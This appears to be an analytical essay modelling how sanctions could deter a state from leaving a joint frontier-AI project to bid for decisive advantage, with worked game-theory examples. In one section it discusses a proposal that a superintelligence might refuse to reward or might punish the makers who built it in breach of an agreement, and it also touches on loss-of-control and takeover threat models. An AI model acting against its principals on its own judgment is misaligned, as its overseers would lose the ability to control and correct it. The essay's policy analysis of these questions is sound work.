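# Deterring defection from a joint AI project when the defector's bid for decisive advantage may fail

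## Leaving a joint AI project as a gamble

A joint AI project is a shared programme in which several states agree to develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, together and not separately. The members would pool money, computing power and researchers, and each could use models that it might not manage to build alone. They would also have more time to understand each system before pressing ahead, because they would be under less pressure to race each other. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Amodei had in mind companies and governments that slow down in parallel, but the same benefit would be a main reason to join a single programme.

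Defection means breaking the project's terms to develop frontier AI alone. A member could do this openly, by announcing its withdrawal and turning its data centres over to a national programme. Or it could stay and keep using the shared models and research while secretly training a stronger system. A blog post on game theory, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), points out that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is easier to keep secret than nuclear work. Nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, while AI development happens inside data centres and produces a computer file. Large training runs still need a great many chips, however, and Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, lists an unusual jump in computing power use among the warning signs that rival states could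 agree to watch for.

### The climate club and its assumption

Climate economists have worked out how penalties could hold a voluntary agreement together. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) starts by explaining why climate treaties tend to fail. Emissions harm every country, wherever they come from, so a self-interested government sets its carbon price by the harm done at home. In Nordhaus's simple model, that price equals the country's share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Ten countries of equal size would each choose a tenth of the efficient price. With actual country sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient price.

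Treaties without penalties improve on this only a little. Each new member raises the carbon price that all members must charge, which widens the gap between that price and the one each would choose alone. A country that leaves still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's analysis of identical countries, only coalitions of two or three were stable.

The remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a ton, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus found that a fairly low tariff is enough to secure high participation if the target price is at most about $50 a ton.

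One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. An AI project starts with an advantage over a climate treaty here, because partners can refuse a country their models and chips, whereas nobody can exclude it from the benefits of a stable climate. The advantage is only partial, because a defector would still benefit from the partners' restraint, which would make the race easier to win.

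The club also depends on outsiders staying within reach of punishment, which climate policy can take for granted. A country that refuses to price carbon saves some money, but the tariff takes away more than it saved, and burning more coal does not make the country immune to tariffs. A state that leaves a joint AI project, however, may be seeking an advantage that would make it immune to punishment.

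### Decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the holder's circumstances. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

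Here, "decisive advantage" means a lead in AI large enough that others can no longer seriously harm the state that holds it. Such a lead could fall well short of world domination and still make sanctions ineffective. The state would only need to be able to do without its partners' markets, chips and models, and to ward off an attack. It would probably reach this point in stages, and might be able to withstand tariffs while it still had every reason to fear a missile strike.

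Whether a lead in AI could give any state a decisive advantage is an open question, but a state can decide to leave a joint project just because it believes one might. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the prizes people expect from AGI, such as a permanent end to strategic competition, can affect decisions about whether to build or cooperate even if they aren't real, as long as the decision-makers believe in them. Some developers encourage this belief. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, says that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

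Threats of tariffs, embargoes or expulsion won't deter a member that feels sure its bid for decisive advantage will succeed, because it expects that nobody will be able to carry them out afterward. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a state with a protected arsenal can absorb a first strike and still hit back. According to the blog post, a state has no equivalent if its rival gets to a controllable superintelligence first.

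### Three outcomes of a bid

The post presents the pessimistic case as a table that ranks each state's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If two states both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 2. A state that defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Defection is therefore better for each state whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing starts out with the same ranks, but the gain from defecting shrinks with the fish stock, and over a long horizon cooperation becomes the best result for each side. The post does not expect the ranks to change this way for AGI, because capability does not wear out with use and whoever reaches AGI first may lock in the lead.

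The weak point of this table is the 4 it gives to lone defection. That is the rank of a win, but a state that defects gains only a chance of winning. The post partly concedes this. It says that if racing makes a developer likely to lose control of what it builds, lone defection is worth closer to 1 than to 4. It adds that cyberattacks, stolen models and openly published models may prevent a winner from keeping its advantage. Taken seriously, these concessions replace the single number with a gamble that has three outcomes.

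| Outcome of the bid | What happens | What a later sanction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The defector reaches decisive advantage | Nothing: the defector is out of reach |
| Shortfall | The defector does not reach it | Impose a real loss |
| Catastrophe | Disaster strikes everyone, for instance because the defector loses control of its AI | Nothing: punishment has lost its meaning |

Ordinary sanctions matter only if the defector's bid falls short without causing a catastrophe. If a government puts its chances at 50% for success, 40% for shortfall and 10% for catastrophe, a sanction matters in four cases out of ten, however harsh it is. If a research breakthrough then raises the chance of success to 80% and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the sanction matters in only one case out of ten. It loses three quarters of its weight in the government's decision, although the partners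 have not softened it.

The break-even odds are the odds of success at which defecting and staying are worth the same to the member. They depend on the prize, the sanction and the value of staying. If the odds of success are lower than that, the member is better off staying. But the member decides based on the odds it believes it has, so an overconfident government is harder to deter than a well-informed one in the same position. Partners who privately know that the bid would fail gain nothing from that knowledge unless they can convince the government considering it.

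A defector that fails to gain a decisive advantage might still end up with the best AI in the world and a thriving export business. Its partners could close their markets to it, but that sanction would deter defection only if it outweighed those gains. The bid could also end in catastrophe, a harm that the partners don't impose and can't call off. Fear of catastrophe may deter a member without any sanction, but only to the extent that the member thinks catastrophe is more likely if it leaves than if it stays.

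### The sanctions and their credibility

The partners would have four main kinds of sanction to choose from:

- Exclusion: they cut the defector off from the project's models, computing power and benefits.
- Trade and finance measures: they impose tariffs or embargoes, freeze assets, or bar the defector's banks from their payment systems.
- Chip cutoffs: they stop selling it advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and close their data centres to its remote use.
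- A return to racing: they drop their own restraint and develop frontier AI at full speed.

Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, which players impose through moves in the game they are already playing, from external ones, which draw on an unrelated relationship. Resuming the AI race would be an internal penalty, and a tariff on the defector's cars or steel would be an external one. The record of environmental treaties favours external penalties. According to a review by the economist Scott Barrett that Nordhaus cites, very few treaties on global public goods have got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and those few include external penalties. But in those fields no violator could hope to escape the penalty by committing a larger violation, so the record applies only to a member that falls short of its commitments, not to one that bids for decisive advantage.

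If the partners cut off the defector's chips or return to racing while the bid is still under way, they can make it less likely to succeed, as well as making failure worse for the defector. To do this, they must detect the defection within the response window, the period after a secret defection begins in which they can still act before it becomes decisive. Threatening to respond does little to deter defection if the partners would notice it only after the window had closed.

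A sanction's size is the loss it would inflict on a defector whose bid failed, and its credibility is the probability, as the defector sees it, that the partners would impose it. Increasing one can reduce the other. A full embargo on a large economy would do the defector great harm, but it would also hurt the partners' own firms, so the defector may expect them to choose a weaker sanction. A modest tariff is credible but small compared with the advantage the defector hopes to gain. Exclusion from the project would do the partners little harm, but after a failed bid they might prefer to readmit the defector and get inspectors into its data centres. A threat to resume racing is credible because frightened partners would probably do so anyway, but carrying it out would bring back the danger that the project was meant to reduce.

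Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests that a pact between states that do not trust each other should make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. This is a sensible aim, but severe consequences deter only a cheater who expects to survive long enough to face them.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

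No group of states has set up such a project, so there is no enforcement clause to examine. The United States and China have only got as far as arranging talks. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet in November, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, noted that by the middle of that month public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Later that month, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

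In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The proposals go further than the agreements. In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, having companies in democracies jointly limit the pace of progress, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Wagman proposes that the US and China agree in advance on the warning signs that would lead both to slow down or pause. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls on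 governments to ban superintelligence outright.

The nearest thing to a climate club for AI is another of Amodei's ideas, a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among trusted partners and restricts its adversaries' access to them. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the dangers cross the coalition's borders, since a biological weapon designed with a frontier model threatens members and non-members alike. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and the Chinese government responded by calling the slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

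The threat of a chip cutoff would do little to deter a state that already cannot buy the best chips. The threat would be a stronger deterrent for China only if membership of a joint project had first given it access to those chips.

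## How large a punishment must be: one-decision models

In the simplest models of defection from a joint project, a member decides once whether to stay for good or make its bid for decisive advantage. These models are enough to work out how harsh a sanction must be to deter defection, and when no sanction is harsh enough. They leave out repeated dealings between the partners, which can change the answers.

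### The deterrence condition

Let C be the value to the member of staying in the project, V the value of a successful bid, and L the value of a shortfall that nobody punishes, in which the defector keeps whatever AI, revenue and standing it has built up. Leaving catastrophe aside for now, a bid succeeds with probability p and falls short with probability 1 − p. If it falls short, the partners impose a sanction S with probability q, the credibility of their threat. The expected loss from the sanction is qS, so a shortfall is worth L − qS to the defector.

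Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected value of defecting, and the member stays if staying is worth at least as much:

C ≥ pV + (1 − p)(L − qS)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pV + (1 − p)L − (1 − p)qS. Moving the sanction to one side and everything else to the other gives (1 − p)qS ≥ pV + (1 − p)L − C. Dividing by q(1 − p) then gives the smallest sanction that works:

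S ≥ [pV + (1 − p)L − C] / [q(1 − p)]

The numerator is the temptation, which is how much more an unpunished bid is worth than staying in the project. If it is zero or negative, the partners need no sanction. The denominator is the probability that the defector is punished, which requires that the bid fail and that the partners then carry out their threat. If a government puts that probability at one in four, the sanction must be at least four times the temptation.

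Solving the same condition for p gives the break-even odds:

p* = (C − L + qS) / (V − L + qS)

A harsher or more credible sanction raises the break-even odds, and a bigger prize lowers them.

All these values are the government's own and already include its attitude to risk. Only their relative sizes matter, so a convenient scale puts losing everything at 0 and staying at 1. V = 3 then means that the government would be equally happy to stay or to take a gamble with a one in three chance of decisive advantage and a two in three chance of losing everything.

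### A worked example

Suppose success is worth 3, an unpunished shortfall is worth 0.8, and staying in the project is worth 1. A failed defector is then somewhat worse off than a loyal member, even if the partners do nothing.

| Success odds | Value of an unpunished bid | Sanction needed if the threat is certain | Sanction needed if the threat is half believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
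| 30% | 1.46 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 2.34 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 17.8 | 35.6 |

If the bid has a 10% chance of success, almost any penalty is enough to deter defection, but at 90% the partners would have to take away nearly 18 times what membership is worth. Most of the increase comes from the defector being less likely to be punished. As the bid's chance of success rises from 50% to 90%, the temptation roughly doubles, from 0.9 to 1.78, but the chance that it falls short drops from 50% to 10%, so the sanction has to be about ten times as large.

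If defecting and falling short of decisive advantage were worth 1.2 when unpunished, defecting would beat staying even for a member with no chance of decisive advantage. The partners would need a sanction of 0.2, imposed with certainty, just to deter that member.

### The ceiling on deterrence

The partners can't take more from a defector than it has. In the example a failed defector has 0.8, so the sanctions needed at 50%, 70% and 90% are all too large to impose. With no sanction the break-even odds are 9%. A certain sanction of 0.8 raises them to 33%. If the government thinks that sanction has only a 50% chance of being carried out, the break-even odds are 23%, the same as for a certain sanction half as large.

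When the sanction is certain and total, qS equals L, the two cancel, and the break-even odds become C/V, however comfortable an unpunished failure would have been. Punishment after a failed bid cannot raise the break-even odds above this ratio. If membership is worth 1 and success is worth 3, the ratio is one third, so a government that gives its bid a 40% chance will defect whatever the partners threaten to do afterward.

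They can still raise the ceiling by making membership more attractive. If a larger share of the project's benefits raised the value of staying to 1.5, the ceiling would rise to 50%. The ceiling would also be 50%, without any concession, for a government that cared less about dominating others and valued success at only 2.

The value of staying also depends on how far a member trusts the others. If a member sees a 20% chance that a partner will secretly win and leave it with nothing, a membership otherwise worth 1 is worth only 0.8, and the ceiling falls to 27%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar case in which the United States is close to building artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build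 it if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A state that puts its own survival first then builds the system, although it knows that this could end in human extinction.

### Lowering the success odds

The partners can also try to make the bid fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will use cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out this argument, known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Such a threat lowers p without changing S, so it can deter a government that no later punishment would.

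The two kinds of measure reinforce each other. Take a member with success odds of 40% and the values of the worked example:

- With no countermeasures, defecting is worth 1.68.
- With a certain sanction of 0.8, it is worth 1.2.
- With success odds cut to 30% and no sanction, it is worth 1.46.
- With both measures, it is worth 0.9.

The member stays only in the last case. The sanction makes failure worse for the defector, so each percentage-point drop in its chance of success lowers its expected payoff by 0.030, up from 0.022. A lower chance of success also makes the sanction more likely to apply. Tariffs therefore deter more when partners can also cut off a defector's chip supply early.

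Sabotage is also dangerous because states can use it against rivals that have broken no agreement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium, where each side plays the strategy that is best for it whatever the other does, they sabotage each other.

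### Adding catastrophe

Suppose now that a bid also has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, which the defector values at 0, the same as losing everything. The chance of a shortfall falls to 1 − p − d, and the sanction needed becomes:

S ≥ [pV + (1 − p − d)L − C] / [q(1 − p − d)]

A risk of catastrophe makes the bid less attractive, which lowers the numerator, but it also leaves fewer cases in which the partners can punish the defector, which lowers the denominator. In the worked example, a 10% risk of catastrophe, taken entirely from the chance of a shortfall, reduces the value of an unpunished bid by 0.08. The sanction needed then falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63, if the chance of success is 30%, but rises from 1.8 to 2.05 if it is 50%.

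Below C/V, the same ceiling as before, sanctions can work, and the risk of catastrophe slightly reduces the sanction the partners need. Above C/V, the sanction needed was already impossible, and the risk makes it larger.

The risk lowers the sanction needed by more if it also reduces the chance of success. Suppose that a bid would be equally likely to succeed or fall short if nothing went badly wrong, and that there is a 10% chance that something does. Success and shortfall then have a probability of 45% each, and the sanction needed is about 1.6, which is less than 1.8 but still twice what a failed defector has to lose.

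A government may also think human extinction far worse than its own ruin. If it values catastrophe at −5 and defecting adds a 10% risk of it, the value of the bid falls by a further 0.5. Only the added risk counts, because C already includes the joint project's own risk. With a 50% chance of success and a 40% chance of a shortfall, a sanction of 0.8, if certain, is then just enough to deter the bid. A strong fear of catastrophe can therefore make deterrence work where sanctions alone would fail.

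The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues instead that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction and race, because the whole world shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. But a government destroyed in a catastrophe loses just as much whether or not others are destroyed too. It can rationally ignore the risk only if the danger is equally great whatever it does, for instance because its rival is already racing. A defector from a joint project that is holding together would itself create much of the danger.

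### Aarne and Petrie's model

Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a similar choice in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on AI chips with a built-in secure processor. The processor could prove to other states what the chips have done, or block uses that an agreement forbids. They examine whether an agreement that relied on such chips would be stable.

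Two major powers, or two blocs, have an agreement in place. Each can keep to it or secretly break it, for example with a forbidden training run. Once the other side detects this, it abandons the agreement as well and the two race without limits. The payoffs are:

- 1 for each side if both keep the agreement;
- U(W) for a side that wins the race without a catastrophe;
- 0 for the side that loses the race;
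- 0 for both if the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability P(doom).

Let w be the chance that the first to defect wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe. The defector expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × w, and the other side expects the same with 1 − w in place of w. The agreement is stable if neither side gains by defecting first:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. The agreement then holds as long as w is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would defect only if it thought its odds of winning were at least about three to one. Aarne and Petrie expect w to be near 50% if the other side detects a violation quickly, and they think it plausible that their chips would make such quick detection possible.

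The result depends heavily on U(W), the value a state places on winning, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. With P(doom) still at 10%, the threshold for w falls to 56% if U(W) is 2, 37% if it is 3 and 11% if it is 10. At a U(W) of 2, an evenly matched state would be close to defecting, although a P(doom) of a third would bring the threshold back up to 75%.

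Aarne and Petrie base their 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise the survey's 5% to 10% because an uncontrolled race should be riskier than AI development in general, and because rivalry could also cause smaller catastrophes such as a great-power war. The exact figure matters less than the value of winning, since the threshold for w is still 70% when P(doom) is 5%.

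#### An error in one of the stability rules

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable for any w if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). That doesn't follow from their inequality. The hardest case for stability is a defector that is certain to win unless catastrophe strikes (w = 1). The condition is then U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must be greater than 1 − 1/U(W).

The two rules agree only when winning is worth 2. When winning is worth 1.5, the printed rule requires a risk above 67%, although 33% is enough. At 4, it requires only 25%, but the correct figure is 75%. If winning is worth 4, P(doom) is 30% and w is 90%, the agreement is stable under the printed rule, but defecting is worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5 times as much as staying. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 threshold, which comes from the inequality itself.

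#### What the loser keeps

The assumption that the losing side gets zero has a bigger effect on the results. The only threat in Aarne and Petrie's model is a return to racing, and they assume that the rival then wins and leaves the defector with nothing. In terms of the deterrence formula, this makes the punishment both certain and total.

Aarne and Petrie call this assumption unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other people than have an AI destroy it. They say that a more accurate value would make defection "somewhat more tempting" in some cases. The effect can be large. If losing the race is still worth 0.4 to the defector, the threshold for w in their main example drops from 74% to 65%. If it is worth 0.8, the threshold drops to 44%, and an evenly matched state, with a 50% chance of winning, would defect. The agreement would then need sanctions in addition to the threat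 to race, or a way to push the defector's chances well below 50%.

#### Choice of agreement and other limits

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. If the chips only verify what states do, both sides keep unrestricted computing power and the victim of a violation can respond at once, which keeps w near 50%. But the race that follows could be sudden and very dangerous. If the chips block forbidden uses, a state that gets around the block has a bigger advantage, because its rivals' chips are still restricted. A software flaw that worked on large numbers of chips could quickly give it a massive lead.

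They use the same inequality to ask whether the leading state would join at all, and conclude that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might. In their main example, the leader would join only if its chance of winning were below 74%. For a state with an 80% chance to join, the prize would have to be smaller, the danger greater, or the state that is behind would have to offer concessions. If concessions made the agreement worth 1.1 to the leader instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 81%.

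Aarne and Petrie discuss other limits of the model. Real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, and partners would not treat them all alike. If P(doom) is high enough, defection is irrational in the model even for a state certain to win the race. In reality, a state with a large lead could give up some of it to work more carefully, which would reduce the danger enough to make defection rational again.

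### When restraint needs no sanctions

Some writers think rivals have good reason to hold back without any threat of punishment. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on Just Security, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that others, including independent auditors, can verify.

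In a one-decision model, their claim holds only if staying is worth more than an unpunished bid. With the values of the worked example and no risk of catastrophe, this requires the odds of success to be below 9%. If success is worth 1.5, the threshold rises to 29%. Verification would help by reducing the head start that a secret defector can gain, which lowers its odds of success. Otherwise, whether the claim holds depends on the payoffs, and modellers have chosen very different ones.

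*The Manhattan Trap* is among the most optimistic. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They rate racing alone so low because they think a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. The numbers are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman say their analysis would hold even if states preferred restraint only mildly. But holding back would then require much more trust. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

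*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In its model, if nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or causes a catastrophe. Restraint is stable if the probability of catastrophe is greater than W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad catastrophe is, both compared with the present. This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

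This is the corrected version of Aarne and Petrie's rule on a different scale. A catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good corresponds to a U(W) of about 1.11, so the required risk is 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%. The printed rule would have required 90%. Aarne and Petrie chose a U(W) of 1.5, which makes catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good, so they need a risk of 33% for the same guarantee.

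The post calls a ratio of 9 to 1 fairly conservative, because catastrophe would mean the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader replied that individual leaders might see it differently, since building superintelligence quickly could save them from ageing and death. The author doubted that people in government take this into account, though the heads of AI companies might. Deterrence depends on the values of whoever makes the decision, which may differ from the national interest.

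Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, are more pessimistic about restraint. In the single-round version of their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI first. That country gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller but positive payoff B. Each country can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

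If A is 3, B is 1 and x is 20%, the danger must reduce each country's payoff by at least 0.6 to keep both at the baseline pace. The model includes no punishment for accelerating. A sanction S that applied only when the accelerating country failed to come first would reduce its expected payoff by xS. If the danger reduced payoffs by only 0.3 (c = 0.3), the sanction would need to be 1.5, but the country would have only 0.7 left to lose.

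| Model | Value of mutual restraint | What a lone defector gets if it wins | What it gets if it does not win or cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | 1 | 1.5 in the main example | 0 |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | 0 | W | No such outcome |
| Abraham and colleagues | Average of A and B | A − c | B − c |

The models therefore disagree about both the prize and what happens to a defector that fails. What happens after failure also affects the common argument, made about the United States and China in a Lawfare article, that close rivals have most to gain from a truce. In a close race, each side's chance of success is near 50%. If a failed defector is left with nothing, a truce is better than defecting as long as success is worth less than twice as much as staying. If a failed defector goes unpunished and still gets 0.8 times the value of staying, success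 has to be worth less than 1.2 times that value.

### Whether success escapes all punishment

Every calculation so far assumes that a defector that reaches decisive advantage gets the full prize. Other models don't let the defector escape punishment this way. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) imagines a consortium of states and companies that share their models. Within 72 hours of a verified violation, an automatic system cuts the violator off from the shared models and restricts its computing resources. Young proves that cooperation can last under certain conditions, including that the punishment is credible, but the defector in this model never becomes too powerful to punish. Exclusion would not deter a state that had copied the shared models and could already do without its partners' computing power.

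A government would value winning less if it feared a coup. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over their own country as over foreign rivals, which would make a successful coup much more likely. Leaders who expected to control the system themselves might instead value winning more.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that an AI built by defectors could itself punish them. States, companies and the public would widely endorse a norm that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. A superintelligence that shared human values would understand treachery and would probably know about the norm from its training data. It could then refuse to reward the people who built it in breach of the agreement,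 or punish them. Would-be defectors would know this in advance. The norm would not set detailed rules for AI development, and Manheim thinks it would need far less unanimity than other proposals.

If defectors believed that their own AI might punish them, the threat would cover the case that ordinary sanctions miss, because it affects a defector only if its bid succeeds in building superintelligence. Suppose that staying is worth 1, success is worth 3, and the defector thinks there is a one in four chance that its AI will take everything away. Success is then worth 2.25 on average, and the highest success odds at which sanctions can deter a bid rise from 33% to 44%. With a one in three chance, success is worth 2 and the limit is 50%. With a two in three chance, success is worth no more than staying, so a certain and total sanction after a shortfall would deter a bid at any success odds.

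Those beliefs would be hard to create. Manheim concedes that an AI might be loyal only to its makers and care nothing for agreements or widely held norms. Manheim argues that building such a system would be disastrous and self-defeating, because nobody could trust it, and hopes that most actors would not try. But a state that seeks decisive advantage has a strong reason to want an AI that obeys it. The state could remove the agreement from the training data, train the system to disregard it, or tell the system that the other side had cheated first. Manheim thinks the norm could become so well known that hiding it from an AI would be nearly impossible, but an AI can know about a norm without acting on it.

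The partners also cannot demonstrate the threat, because the system that would carry it out does not exist yet. A defector that took the threat seriously might just spend longer making its AI obedient. An AI that would overrule its makers to enforce an agreement could also overrule the members of a joint project, so they might hesitate to build one. Manheim says the norm would not be enough to ensure safety but could shift incentives at least marginally.

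The proposal also requires an AI independent enough to judge its makers and act against them. A state might gain a decisive advantage with less independent AI, such as many obedient systems that speed up its weapons research and defend its networks. Manheim's punishment would not apply to such a bid.

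## How time changes the calculation: repeated and staged models

A member of a joint AI project would have many chances to defect. It could reconsider with every new model, budget or inspection, after seeing how its partners had behaved. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation that would break down in a single encounter, because a player that defects loses the future benefits of cooperating. A bid for decisive advantage weakens this effect, because a successful bid ends the dealings.

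### The grim trigger

The simplest way to punish defection in a repeated game is the grim trigger. Every player cooperates until someone defects, and then everyone defects for good. In a joint AI project, a single secret training run would lead to permanent racing.

Suppose that two players meet in round after round, and that after each round there is a probability δ that they will meet again. In each round, R is what each player gets if both cooperate, P is what each gets if both defect, and T is what a lone defector gets. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so lasting cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). A defector gets T once and then P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much if:

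δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing repeated games with an AI, applies this threshold to its game. A lone defector gets 7 points more than it would under mutual cooperation and 20 more than under mutual defection. The grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 7/20, or 35%. The experimenters set that chance at 80%.

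Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply, so permanent mutual defection is also stable. Cooperation also requires that the players be unsure when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, both defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

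### When a defection can win the game

The threshold assumes that the other player can always punish a defector in the next round. Suppose instead that a defection has some chance of ending the game in victory. If mutual defection is set at 0 a round, cooperation is worth 13 and lone defection 20. With an 80% chance of another round, continued cooperation is worth 65 and a failed defection is worth 20. If victory is worth three times as much as continued cooperation, or 195, defection breaks even when its chance of victory is (65 − 20) / (195 − 20), or about 26%.

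A longer future does little to deter defection here, though in an ordinary repeated game it makes defection less and less attractive. If the chance of another round rises to 99%, staying is worth 1,300 and victory 3,900, and the break-even odds rise only to 33%. They can't go above one third, the ratio of the value of staying to the value of winning, because a longer future also gives the winner longer to enjoy its advantage. Permanent racing therefore has the same limit as any other punishment that comes after a failed bid.

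*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much more the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike. The strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and if it fails, retaliation does damage D. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (1 − π)D/π. With a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage, and doubling the damage would double this threshold.

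In the paper's AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it in every domain. But a joint project member's bid for decisive advantage can fail, so the threat of later punishment still has some deterrent effect.

### The RAND model

In the second half of their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues extend their single-round model to a race that lasts an unknown number of rounds. They argue that standard repeated games miss a critical feature of AGI: it arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game.

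In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. With probability n, AGI does not arrive in that round, and each country collects an interim payoff from the AI it already has:

- g if both keep to the baseline pace;
- b if both accelerate;
- f for a country that accelerates alone.

With probability 1 − n, AGI arrives and the payoffs are the same as in the single-round model. The country that develops it gets A and the other gets B, and each loses c if either accelerated. As before, x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace develops AGI first when its rival accelerates.

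On average, AGI stays away for n/(1 − n) rounds. If both countries hold back throughout, each can expect:

(A + B)/2 + [n/(1 − n)]g

Now suppose that one country accelerates and the other answers with permanent racing from the next round on. AGI may arrive in the round of the defection, before the other country has responded. The defector's chance of coming first is then 1 − x instead of one half, which adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff. If AGI does not arrive in that round, the defector collects f, and both countries get b in every later round until it does. In either case AGI arrives under accelerated development, at a cost of c. Altogether, defecting is worth:

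(A + B)/2 − c + [n/(1 − n)]b + (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(f − b)

The term (A + B)/2 appears in both expressions and drops out. Restraint is worth more if:

[n/(1 − n)](g − b) + c > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(f − b)

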